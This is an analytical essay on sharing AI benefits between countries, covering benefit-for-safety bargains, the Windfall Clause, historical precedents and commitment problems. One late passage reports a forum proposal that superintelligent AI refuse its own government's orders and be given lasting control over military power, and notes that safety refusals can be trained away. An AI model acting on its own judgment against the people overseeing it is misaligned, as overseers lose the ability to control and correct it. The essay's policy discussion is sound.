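It is still undecided who would control the money. Poorer countries have a majority in the UN General Assembly, as they do in WAICO, but contributions would be voluntary, so donors would decide how much there was to spend. Donors could also earmark their money for particular countries or projects, unless the fund's rules prevented it. The UN's other AI bodies cannot require donors to contribute. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, and its scientific panel can advise governments, but Magliveras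 notes that neither can produce binding law.

The rivalry that leads the United States and China to make these offers may also make it harder to raise money for this fund. A government that wants votes or customers gets more credit for a training centre with its own name on it than for a payment into a common account. The fund would then have to rely mainly on donors without such aims, and most of the large ones are cutting aid.

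## Proposals to trade AI benefits for safety commitments

China's offers to developing countries come with no explicit demand. Researchers, mostly in the United States and Britain, have proposed an explicit exchange, in which a country receives AI benefits if it regulates dangerous AI or gives up building the most advanced systems. No government has adopted any of these proposals in full, although governments already use similar arrangements for aircraft safety and money laundering.

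### Paying countries to regulate AI

In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen suggests two bargains for the American government. In the first, the United States compensates countries for joining a coalition on safe AI development, whose members regulate their own developers and keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. In the second, countries accept that the United States will stay ahead, so that it can slow down for safety work without losing its lead.

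Suppose the United States wants South Korea to join the coalition. It offers monitored access to models that American companies don't sell to the public. In return, South Korea licenses its frontier developers, makes data centres report large training runs, and stops companies from releasing models that could help someone build a biological weapon. The figures below are invented and are in billions of dollars a year.

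| | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the models | −1 | +5 |
| South Korea's safety rules | +3 | −2 |
| Total | +2 | +3 |

The United States gains 3 from the rules because the harm from a disaster in South Korea could reach America. If South Korea drops the rules, it saves 2 but loses access worth 5 once the United States notices. Even if the United States takes a year to notice, South Korea gains 2 that year and is 3 worse off every year after. If the United States cuts off access without cause, it saves 1, but South Korea stops enforcing the rules and the United States loses 3. With these figures, the agreement is self-enforcing, provided each government can see what the other is doing.

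The result changes if the United States hands over model weights instead. South Korea could then drop the rules and keep its copy. If the copy were still worth 4 the following year, South Korea would do better with an ageing model and no rules (4) than with a current model and the rules (3). It would fall behind later, but a government facing an election might accept that.

Justen suggests ways to make breaking the agreement less attractive. The two sides could move in small, reversible steps, so that neither gives up much before seeing the other do its part. Each could also deposit money with a neutral party and forfeit it if they break the agreement, an idea Justen calls speculative. In the example, a South Korean deposit of more than 1 would cancel the first year's gain from keeping the weights and dropping the rules.

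### How limits on access change the price

A giver can make the same gift safer by limiting it, but each limit lowers what the receiver will do in return.

An older model is less dangerous if misused and gives away less of the leader's advantage. But if the older model is worth only 1.5 to South Korea, the burden of the safety rules outweighs the benefit and South Korea refuses the deal. The older model also has to be better than any model the country can download for free.

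The giver can monitor the receiver's use of the AI system in real time, audit it occasionally or hardly check at all. Close monitoring helps the giver catch someone asking for help with a weapon, but it also reveals what the receiver's ministries and companies are working on. Those ministries and companies may then keep their most valuable work off the system.

**Revocability.** The threat of losing access keeps South Korea to its side of the deal, but the provider could also use that threat in a trade dispute. If South Korea saw a 10% chance each year of an unjustified cut-off, and the disruption would cause it a loss of 15, it should value access at 3.5 instead of 5. If the chance were 20%, the deal would be worth nothing to it.

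The giver can also share a narrow model, such as one built for medicine or logistics. A narrow model is easier to test than a general one but has fewer uses.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a project led by the United States and its allies that could either serve all users centrally or transfer its model to a licensed organisation in each member country. Inspectors would check that the organisation did not copy the model or retrain it for dangerous uses, much as nuclear inspectors check that power stations do not divert fuel. A local copy would protect the receiving country from being suddenly cut off, but it would give thieves one more place to steal the weights. Central access is the safest way to share AI without spreading dangerous technology, although Justen notes that sharing can create new openings for espionage.

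Restricting when the giver may revoke access would also make revocable access more valuable. Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, ask the G7 for enforceable guarantees of lasting access to computing power, data, models and platforms. If such a guarantee covered every circumstance, the giver could not punish a breach by cutting access. A more workable version would let the giver cut access only after a receiver had broken its safety commitments, and would require notice and an outside panel to judge the facts. However, no panel could force the United States to restore access.

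### Paying countries to accept an American lead

Under the bargain over America's lead in AI, rivals and allies would make different commitments. A rival such as China would stop certain high-risk work and promise not to steal model weights. In exchange, it might receive AI systems that are mainly useful for defence, such as protecting against biological weapons. Allies in the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan, would get money or military protection for supplying the United States and tightening export controls against its competitors.

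Some American policy advice contains a milder form of this. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends helping other countries use AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for frontier computing power of their own. A country that mainly wants better hospitals might gladly accept such an offer. CNAS also wants safeguards to keep the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in computing power. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends using chips as leverage to strike deals with swing states.

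China would be giving up far more, because it would have to abandon any chance of winning the race and trust the winner to treat it well. Defensive tools would be poor compensation, and they are not always purely defensive. Software that finds flaws in a country's own computers can also find them in another country's, and better missile defences can make a rival doubt that its nuclear deterrent still works. Justen accepts that a rival may want some share of power over the technology.

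China would also want to know what the United States planned to do with a secure lead. The bargain makes the world safer only if the Americans use the extra time for safety work, and Justen warns that they might race ahead anyway. The United States could offer a verifiable promise not to build systems with certain offensive capabilities. It would give up little if it did not intend to build them, and China might value the promise more than a medical model.

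#### Racing in order to be paid

Rewarding countries for stopping a programme also gives them a reason to start one, or to speed up before negotiations begin. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea two nuclear reactors and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year in return for freezing its plutonium programme. Countries that had never had such a programme got no similar offer. North Korea probably wanted a bomb for other reasons, so the case does not show that it built the programme to trade it away. The agreement began to break down in late 2002, and nobody finished the reactors.

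Paying countries for restraint could encourage them to race just to collect the payment, though few governments could afford a frontier AI programme for that purpose. China could use its existing programme to seek payment, and a rich Gulf state might announce one. A coalition could avoid rewarding such programmes by paying every country that meets the safety standards, whether or not it has one. But it would then be paying many countries whose restraint it doesn't need, and a self-interested leading country would be tempted to pay them very little.

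### Three plans for a wider coalition

#### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies form a group with three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes. The countries that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. All members would coordinate export controls so that countries outside the group could not build or obtain high-risk systems. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

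The scheme needs the cooperation of the countries that can cut off the supply of chips. Besides Taiwan, these are the Netherlands, home to the only company that makes machines for printing advanced chips, and Japan, South Korea, Germany and Britain, which supply other essential parts or designs. O'Keefe estimates that these allies and the United States together account for more than 90% of the supply chain's value. If the Netherlands or Japan refused to take part, the threat of exclusion would be much weaker.

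The group could function without Kenya, but O'Keefe wants countries like it to join because their membership would make the rules more legitimate, and because China may otherwise offer them technology with fewer conditions. He thinks these countries should take the lead in saying which benefits would make membership attractive, which might include subsidised models, help adapting models to local needs, computing capacity, training or cash. He also insists that a country should not be able to leave with assets that undermine the agreement, such as chips and model weights, which rules out the most lasting gifts.

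O'Keefe leaves open whether China should be a member, but says the plan would be much weaker without China if the country built its own chip industry. China is still far from doing so, and the larger problem for now is that a country expelled from the group could still download a Chinese model a few months behind the best American ones. Exclusion would therefore be a mild punishment unless the expelled country wanted to train frontier systems itself.

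#### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade restrictions more than gifts to secure safety commitments. An International AI Organization would check whether each country's laws and regulators met minimum safety standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to export chips to them. The proposal does not cover military AI.

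Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and the American aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from flying to the United States if the country doesn't meet them.

Punishing a country that breaks an international agreement usually takes effort, and each government would rather leave it to others. Trager and colleagues try to solve this problem by making trade bans a condition of certification. A government that kept importing from an uncertified country would lose its own certificate, so enforcement would continue unless members acted to stop it. The arrangement would be strong while the main markets remained members, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few left, others could follow in turn.

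The plan therefore needs large markets, above all the United States and the European Union, but it can start without most other countries. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack's summary of the report, says a few major players could set up the regime and let their trade rules draw in the rest. Small countries could ask the organization to inspect their AI companies for them, sparing them the cost of a full regulator.

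Certification may be a worse deal for a small country than it looks, because much of what it offers is trade the country already has. If the Philippines sells customer service that relies on AI, staying out would mean losing sales to the import ban. It may join to avoid that loss and end up no richer than before, though it would gain from safer AI, as everyone would. The report also recommends that the organization or a separate body spread safe technology and its benefits, but it gives far less detail on this than on the trade bans.

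The import ban would be hard to apply in 2026. Factories and offices worldwide may be using downloaded Chinese models, and customs officers can't tell which ones are. If China were uncertified, members would have to either ban much ordinary trade or overlook most violations, so in practice the scheme probably needs China to take part too.

To reduce the risk of leaking technology, Trager and colleagues would have national regulators inspect the leading companies, since a foreign inspector might learn trade secrets. But some standards make sense only to people who know how the newest systems work. A leading country could recommend such a standard without explaining it, as governments sometimes give nuclear inspectors intelligence without revealing the source. Other members would have to trust that country's judgment.

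#### The Oxford framework

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) starts from what developing countries need in order to use AI. It combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer and training, and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

A companion piece, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), turns part of this into proposals for the summit India hosted in February 2026. India would offer computing credits and training from its national supercomputers, and host multilingual models that partner countries could adapt. Companies could pool patents or charge poorer countries less for licences, as drug makers have done with some medicines. Countries would form groups around a shared need, such as cloud computing or a reliable electricity grid, instead of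 dividing into North and South.

The main advantage of this plan over the other two is that India and a few partners could begin much of it without permission from Washington or Beijing. Redistribution, by contrast, depends on countries or companies with large AI profits, which have no obvious reason to pay. The companion piece also asks governments to commit to open-weight models. These give countries access that nobody can withdraw, but they are hard to reconcile with non-proliferation once the models become dangerous. The two aims are compatible only if someone tests each model before its release and can block the release.

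| Plan | Cannot work without | Can start without | What a poorer country gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and other chip suppliers | Countries with no role in making chips, and China for now | Models, computing capacity, training or cash |
| Certification | The largest markets, probably including China | Small markets | Continued trade, shared inspectors, perhaps technology |
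| Oxford framework | A convenor such as India, and rich funders for redistribution | The United States and China, for shared models and training | Adaptable models, skills, cheaper licences and some of the profits |

Chips for Peace is the most open to the criticism that sharing entrenches American dominance, because the United States would remain the main supplier and have the most say over who was excluded. Wiaterek and Snoeij, who also worked on the Oxford framework, think benefit sharing is liable to strengthen both leading powers. O'Keefe suggests formal procedures to restrain the most powerful members, which would help only if those members accepted being outvoted. The certification plan would reserve some influence for advanced AI states, as the IAEA's board does for advanced nuclear states, because they might not join otherwise. An American-led scheme can still make a weaker country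 better off than no scheme would, but it would probably not make that country less dependent.

### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause asks companies, instead of countries, to promise a share of the gains. The schedule works like an income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit within its bracket:

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of that profit pledged |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
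| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe gives the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit. Divided equally among roughly 10 billion people, that would be about $49 each.

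A company can make this pledge at a low expected cost because it will probably never have to pay. O'Keefe supposes that a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching such profits by 2060 and, discounting future payments at roughly 10% a year, puts the pledge's expected cost at about $650 million in 2019. A rate of exactly 10% gives closer to $1 billion, but a large technology company could afford either amount. The largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave $447 million in that year alone.

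#### Whether a pledge makes a race safer

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, model how a pledge to give away part of any windfall would affect a race between AI companies. In their model, each firm chooses how safe to be. Safety slows a firm down, and the fastest firm wins, but the safer the winner has been, the lower the chance of a disaster that leaves every firm with nothing. A pledge gives firms less reason to sacrifice safety for speed because it narrows the difference between winning and losing. The winner keeps less of the prize, and the losers care to some extent about the causes that receive the rest.

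In the standard case there are two firms, and each considers its rival's victory half as bad as a disaster. The model's formulas give a 23% chance of disaster without a pledge, which falls to zero if both firms pledge the whole windfall. Both gain from the pledge as long as they value the donated money at least 58% as much as the prize. With five firms, the chance of disaster without a pledge rises to 45%, and the firms would sign even if they valued the donated money only a third as much as the prize.

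A firm that knows it is well ahead can be completely safe and still win, so the pledge costs it money and brings it nothing. A leader with a narrow advantage may still want a pledge. Suppose competition leaves it with only a 40% chance of avoiding disaster, and it values donations 60% as much as the prize. It does best if everyone pledges about 71% of the windfall, which is just enough to make full safety worthwhile. The 10% pledge in O'Keefe's example would raise the chance of avoiding disaster only from 40% to about 43%. His schedule might raise a lot of money for good causes, but in this model it would do little to slow a race.

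These results assume that every competitor signs and that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues leave to later research the cases where some competitors are not firms or the clause crosses borders, though these cases matter most for a race between the United States and China.

#### Why a company cannot commit its government

A Windfall Clause is a contract, and the government of the company's home country is not a party to it. That government could tax the profits before the company pays, restrict transfers abroad, or take over the company. O'Keefe would allow the clause to excuse a company whose taxes and pledges together became too heavy, so a tax rise could reduce what other countries receive even if the company honored the contract. He also sees an advantage in private pledges over taxes, because most tax revenue currently stays in the country that collects it.

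The clause also doesn't require other countries to make any safety commitments. An African government that received some of the money would owe nothing in return, and the company could not offer it a say over American export controls or military AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* argues for spreading the opportunity to benefit from AI early, rather than focusing on redistribution later. This has a practical advantage for a weaker country, because skills and infrastructure it already has don't depend on whether a foreign company is still willing and free to pay in 2060.

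### The Marshall Plan

Justen cites the Marshall Plan as a precedent for sharing out of self-interest. Under the plan, the United States gave western Europe about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952, mostly as grants. That was a little over 1% of American output a year. The same share today would be more than $300 billion a year, nearly twice what all the donors in the OECD's figures gave in aid in 2025.

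Much of the aid arrived as goods. A French company that imported American coal paid for it in francs, so France didn't use up its scarce dollars. The French government put the francs into a special fund and could spend most of the money on rebuilding, but only with American approval, which gave Washington influence over how France rebuilt.

The United States had good reason to keep paying because it benefited from Europe's recovery itself. Richer Europeans could buy more American exports and were less likely to elect communist governments or give in to Soviet pressure.

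To receive the aid, governments had to work towards stable currencies and freer trade with one another. The 1948 law also required American officials to withhold goods that a recipient would use to make products for eastern Europe, if the United States would not export those products there itself. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated such restrictions through a committee called CoCom, which O'Keefe takes as a model for the early stages of Chips for Peace.

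The United States used the aid as leverage at least once, in December 1948, when it suspended aid intended for the Dutch East Indies after the Netherlands attacked the Indonesian republic. Members of Congress threatened to end the rest. The Netherlands gave up its claim to most of Indonesia a year later, though Indonesian resistance and pressure from the United Nations also contributed.

Historians disagree about how much Marshall Plan aid achieved. Alan Milward argued in 1984 that Europe was already recovering before the aid arrived. Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen found in 1993 that the aid was too small to have greatly increased growth through investment. They thought its conditions mattered more because they pushed governments towards market economies. If they are right, modest gifts can have a large effect when they support something governments already partly want to do.

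The closest AI equivalent to the Marshall Plan would be helping a friendly country such as Indonesia or Kenya adopt AI. Its growth would create customers and probably would not threaten the United States. The comparison fits China much less well. The Soviet Union attended the first talks on the Marshall Plan in 1947, then walked out and kept Poland and Czechoslovakia from joining. It objected to the scrutiny of its economy and to American influence in eastern Europe. A rival offered monitored AI in return for inspections might object for the same reasons.

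### Intelsat

The United States went further with communications satellites, sharing ownership and votes. In August 1964 it and ten other countries founded Intelsat to run a single worldwide satellite system. An American company, Comsat, held the American share and managed the system.

| Period | American ownership | American voting power |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 61%, with a guaranteed minimum of just over 50% as new members joined | A veto, but important decisions also needed partners with at least 12.5% of the votes |
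| From 1973 | In proportion to use of the system | No more than 40% of the votes |
| Early 1980s | About a quarter | Too few votes to block a decision alone |
| Late 1990s | About a fifth | The same |

The founding agreement was temporary and required members to negotiate a permanent one. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and tied each country's share to its use of the satellites. Important decisions generally needed two-thirds of the votes, from at least four members. As other countries made more calls, the American share fell below a third and the United States lost its veto. Comsat also gave up managing the system by the end of the 1970s. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

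The United States shared satellite communications mainly out of self-interest. It could launch satellites without its partners but could not earn much from them, because a satellite call needs a ground station at each end, and in most countries a government telephone monopoly controlled the foreign end. European governments could also lay more undersea cables or build their own satellites. They accepted American control in 1964 because the United States was far ahead, then used the promised renegotiation to reduce that control once they had more to bargain with.

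To protect Intelsat, the United States adopted a policy in 1965 that barred American help for foreign satellite systems that would compete with it. When France and West Germany needed a rocket for their Symphonie satellites, the United States agreed to launch them only if the two countries didn't use them commercially. This helped persuade European governments to pay for their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979 and later took much of the commercial launch market. A country that offers others access to its AI only if they agree not to compete similarly risks pushing them to build their own.

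Intelsat also had limited success in including rivals. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded a competing system, Intersputnik, in 1971. China joined Intelsat in 1977.

Forethought, a British research organisation, suggested Intelsat in 2025 as a model for an international project to build advanced AI. Intelsat's best feature for weaker partners was that their influence grew automatically with their use of the system, without renegotiation. An AI project could tie votes to spending on its services or to the supply of chips. The leader would have to agree to this while it still had most of the power, and would agree only if it needed partners as badly as Comsat did.

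Taiwan and the Netherlands could probably insist on such terms today. Poorer countries have less bargaining power over AI than they had over satellite communications. A satellite call to Nairobi had to pass through a ground station like Kenya's first, which opened at Longonot in 1970, but an American company can train an AI model and sell it to most of the world without needing anything from Kenya.

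## Why promises to share weaken as one country pulls far ahead

If AI brings a windfall, a country that promised in advance to share it may be far stronger than the others by the time it arrives. This creates a commitment problem, in which a deal would leave both countries better off, but one of them will later gain by breaking it and nobody will be able to stop it. The other country foresees this and refuses to sign.

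### A generous offer that a weaker country should refuse

Suppose country A leads in AI. Country B supplies parts for A's data centres and has a modest AI programme of its own. A expects a windfall of $1 trillion in ten years. It asks B to close its programme and sell parts only to A. In return, it offers B $20 billion now and $200 billion when the windfall arrives. Both countries value future money as much as present money.

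| | A now | A later | A's total | B now | B later | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B refuses | 50 | 700 | 750 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Both keep the deal | 30 | 800 | 830 | 20 | 200 | 220 |
| A breaks the deal later | 30 | 995 | 1,025 | 20 | 5 | 25 |

If A kept its promise, signing would nearly triple B's total. But in ten years A will be able to make the parts itself, and B will have no AI programme to go back to. A would then pay only 5 to avoid the trouble B could cause, so it would gain 195 by breaking its promise. B should expect only 25 from the deal, so it should refuse.

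A bigger promise would not help, because B would still expect to get 5 if A offered 400 later instead of 200. A could pay more now, but B would need 75 today to match what it gets by refusing, and A has only 50. The deal fails, although keeping it would have left A 80 and B 140 better off.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon used this problem to explain why governments sometimes fight when both would be better off settling. A declining country may start a war even if it expects no attack, because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. This can happen even when the two governments understand each other perfectly and neither is especially greedy.

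The problem is worse when power shifts quickly. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side could win by force grows in a single period by more than the surplus from a peaceful settlement. Suppose war would destroy 20% of everything at stake and both sides care about the future almost as much as the present. A country would fight now if it expected its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points by the next period. If the same fall took forty years, the rising country could compensate the other side for each small change as it happened. A lead in AI that grows slowly is therefore much easier to bargain over than a sudden one.

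Fearon uses Finland in 1939 as an example of a weak country refusing a concession. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. The Soviet Union invaded, and Finland eventually lost more territory than Stalin had first demanded. But the Finns' suspicion was reasonable, because Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that autumn and lost their independence within a year.

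### Promises from a country that may soon need nobody

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a United States that might gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, meaning a lead so large that it could get its way against all other countries and stay in that position. They ask how it could convince rivals that it would not use such a lead to threaten their survival. If it can't, the rivals may attack before it gains that lead. A promise to share a windfall is a smaller commitment, but it depends on the same trust, since a government that could crush its partner could also stop paying it.

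The first difficulty is what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A government's behaviour today is weak evidence of how it would behave with far more power. Penalties also shrink relative to what is at stake. Losing $100 billion would hurt any government now, but it would matter much less to one whose economy had grown tenfold.

The "type-shift problem" is that the government that made the promise may change. Officials leave, and those who stay may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. The Iran nuclear deal shows how quickly a government can change. In 2015 Iran agreed to ship most of its enriched uranium abroad in return for relief from sanctions. The American government that signed the deal may well have meant to keep it, but in 2018 a new president left the agreement and restored American sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that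 Iran was complying.

The usual penalties for breaking a promise also lose force. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if they gained from it. Other governments can refuse to trade or sign new agreements, but this works only while the leading country needs their trade or cooperation. Sanctions hurt Iran because it could not replace the banks and markets it lost. A country whose AI systems design its medicines, run its factories and defend its borders would have less to fear from an embargo.

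Patell and Guest accept that a leading country would still lose something by ruining its reputation, because ruling resentful countries may be less attractive than getting rich in peace. They doubt that this is enough to make a public pledge believable.

#### What the signalling game requires

Patell and Guest set out the argument as a game in three steps:

1. A's government knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but B does not. A makes a pledge and sets the price it will pay if it breaks it.
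2. B decides whether to attack before A pulls ahead. An attack would be costly for both.
3. If B holds back, A gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it against B. An aggressive government gains from doing so, less the price of breaking its pledge. A restrained one gains nothing.

The pledge reassures B only if an aggressive government would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain by using its advantage. Suppose that gain is 1,000. If breaking the pledge would lose it 100, an aggressive government will make the pledge, wait, and break it for a net gain of 900. If it would lose 1,000 or more, even an aggressive government will keep its word, and B no longer needs to know which kind of government it faces.

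In this game, money that A spends whether or not it keeps its word achieves nothing, because it doesn't change what A will want to do later. An aggressive government would be just as willing to spend the money, since such a government has even more to gain from avoiding an attack. By this logic, a leading country's generous sharing today is little evidence of what it will do with a windfall. *Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends that the United States build a record of kept promises in the coming years. Such a record should help with ordinary agreements, but it would be weak evidence of how a country would act once none of its earlier reasons for keeping them applied.

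If A's restrained government might turn aggressive, B should hold back from war only if the chance of that is no greater than the harm war would do to B divided by the harm A could do to it. If war would do B 20 units of harm and submission would do it 100, B can tolerate up to a 20% chance. This limit matters when the penalty for breaking the pledge is too small to stop an aggressive government, since a large enough penalty should make the pledge hold whoever is in office.

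### What could make the promise hold

A promise to share should be easier to secure than a promise not to dominate, because the leader gains less by breaking it. In the example with B's parts, A would keep its promise if breaking it meant losing more than 195. The remedies below impose such a loss, reduce how much B has to rely on the promise, or make the promise harder for A to break.

#### Early transfers

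B keeps whatever it receives before A pulls ahead. Fearon points out that a rising country may want to give its rivals some of the sources of its new strength so that they no longer have a reason to attack. He sees this in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let others gain some too. In AI, the equivalents are chips, factories, trained engineers and published model weights, all of which countries already receive. A can't easily take these back, but they lose value as A's technology improves.

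A cannot hand over a windfall that doesn't exist yet, but it could hand over shares in its AI companies, which would rise in value if the windfall came. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that countries such as Britain and Japan invest heavily in the leading firms in return for guaranteed access to their models. Foreign governments can already buy shares in listed technology companies, but A's government would decide whether foreign owners got paid. Western governments used similar power in 2022 when they froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves.

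#### Assets in escrow

Country A could back its promise with a deposit in escrow that it would lose by not sharing, as *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests. The United States used escrow in January 1981, when it moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England. Iran got access to the money once it had released its American hostages. That exchange was over within days, whereas an AI deal would have to last for years.

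If A gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then to break its promise. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as the deposit instead of money. A would keep many chips in another country and run them remotely for as long as it liked, but the host could seize or destroy them if A broke its promise. The campus in Abu Dhabi already gives the UAE some of this power, though nobody designed it as a guarantee.

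The chips would have to be worth more to A than keeping the promise would cost, so their number would have to grow with A's economy. A could still build enough data centres at home to do without them, or take them back by force. The host would also have to be willing to act against A, and a small state that relied on A for protection might not be.

#### Staged exchange

Fearon's later work, which Powell summarises, supports moving in small steps. When countries bargain over territory that affects their military strength, they can avoid war as long as each concession changes the balance only slightly. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, would change it sharply.

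Arms control treaties have often worked in stages. For AI, *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that China could halt its most advanced work without dismantling the programme, and restart it if the United States broke the deal. Restarting would not fully undo the halt, because a programme that stood still for two years would be two years further behind. Either side can end a staged deal at any point, and a sudden breakthrough could put one country so far ahead that it has little reason to keep its promise to share.

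#### Verification and automatic penalties

B can see whether a payment has arrived without sending inspectors, but checking a promise about military AI is much harder. Patell and Guest explain that rivals would have to confirm both that America's known systems lacked dangerous abilities and that it had no secret systems. The second check might require tracking most of the large computers in the country. No international body does anything like this for AI today, and A could expel the inspectors of one that did.

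Verification also helps only if someone can respond to a violation. Under the Iran deal, UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this penalty against Iran in 2025, but Iran had no comparable way to penalise the United States for leaving the deal in 2018. Patell and Guest suggest a technical version of an automatic penalty, in which a surprise attack by the United States would lock or damage some key US systems. But the leader could try to remove a penalty it had built into its own systems.

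#### Shared control

A could give B a vote on how it uses its most powerful systems, or a physical way to shut them down. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* proposes "kill switches" on American data centres, which allies could use if Washington cut off their access to AI. No foreign government has such a switch or a veto over a leading AI company. Whoever guards the data centres could probably disable the switch, so it would protect B only while A needed B's cooperation, as the United States needed its partners in Intelsat.

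Patell and Guest also consider giving the American Congress more control over the use of force, which would make a sudden change of policy less likely. But depending on its wording, such a law might not cover attacks by AI systems. A 2014 bill, for example, covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI systems might do neither. A later Congress could also repeal the law.

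#### Limits built into the technology

AI developers already publish documents describing how their systems should behave, and train the systems to follow them. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these documents. The LessWrong post goes further, proposing that superintelligent AI refuse to help the United States crush its partners, and perhaps also ensure that those partners keep their access to frontier AI.

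Nobody can yet make an AI system reliably refuse to help with weapons, and anyone with the weights can cheaply train the refusals away. The United States could also build a new system without the limit, or use the old one for research that later leads to weapons. To make the limit permanent, it would have to give AI lasting control over its military and political power. The post accepts that this might seem "insane" to Americans and suggests a two-year promise instead.

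Limits built into the chips might be harder to remove. Aarne and Petrie describe a design in which two rival blocs each supply one of the security processors on an AI chip, and the chip locks if the two disagree. Inspectors would take apart and test about one finished device in 1,000. If someone had slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. The technology may take several years to develop, and A could try to make chips without the lock in secret.

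Weapons could also have built-in limits. An "active shield" would fire only after an enemy attack, but it would have to identify an attack correctly, and both sides would have reason to fool it. Making a weapon shut down when it enters a particular country's airspace is simpler, because the weapon only has to detect its own location.

### Whether any country will get that far ahead

The commitment problem is most severe if one country gains a decisive strategic advantage, which may never happen. To be safe from China or Russia, the United States would have to limit the damage from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept. That probably means finding or stopping almost every missile, and Patell and Guest cite several analysts who doubt that AI would make this possible. An advantage might also be temporary, in which case the promise would have to last only until others caught up, and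 a leader that expected to need partners again would have reason to protect its reputation.

Uncertainty can help as well. In the example, B refused because it was sure that A would cheat. If B saw at least a 28% chance that A would keep its word, it would do better to accept the original offer. A larger promise would then help too, since a 14% chance would be enough if A offered 400 later. Patell and Guest similarly think that modest measures could be enough to keep a rival from attacking if the rival is unsure whether the United States will gain a decisive advantage or abuse it. But *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that if other governments believe the United States will soon be able to break promises freely, they may refuse every deal, even if that belief is wrong.

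#### The outgrowth argument

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country leading in AI could become dominant through economic growth alone, without using force. Today, a country with twice the output of another keeps that ratio if both grow at the same rate. If machines could do nearly all work, a country could spend its output on more machine workers, which would produce more output. Growth would speed up as an economy got larger, so the larger economy would pull away. Under the equation Davidson uses, two economies that start at 2 to 1 are at 6 to 1 by the time the larger has grown fivefold, and at 51 to 1 by the time it has grown fiftyfold.

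Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much. He also considers several objections, including that countries that trade freely grow together, so a leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else combined. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. He seems to mean an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives 73%. A single precedent is weak evidence that this would happen again.

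The leader would also depend on foreign suppliers, especially for chips. Davidson replies that a leader with most of the world's output could survive a temporary fall in production, and so could demand trade terms that preserved its lead. If he is right, the leader's dependence would protect its suppliers only for a while.

Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. Other countries can copy what the leader has discovered, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their systems to German manufacturers, for example, so many of the new robots would end up in Germany. He tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies extend their controls on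 AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

Current American policy could widen the gap between countries or narrow it. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries left others behind, and presents technology exports as a route to American dominance, but those exports could also help other countries keep up.

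A commenter replying to Davidson under the LessWrong post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that he overestimates how far technology would spread, because few people would know any secrets worth stealing once AI systems did the important research. The commenter thinks even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a sizeable head start and the others neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong embargo. That last condition is important because it is hard to see why the others would do nothing.

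Allies that helped a leader shut out everyone else would also face a commitment problem, because they could be shut out later. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. He thinks a shared ideology or AI-enabled commitments might prevent this, but a small ally would rely heavily on both.

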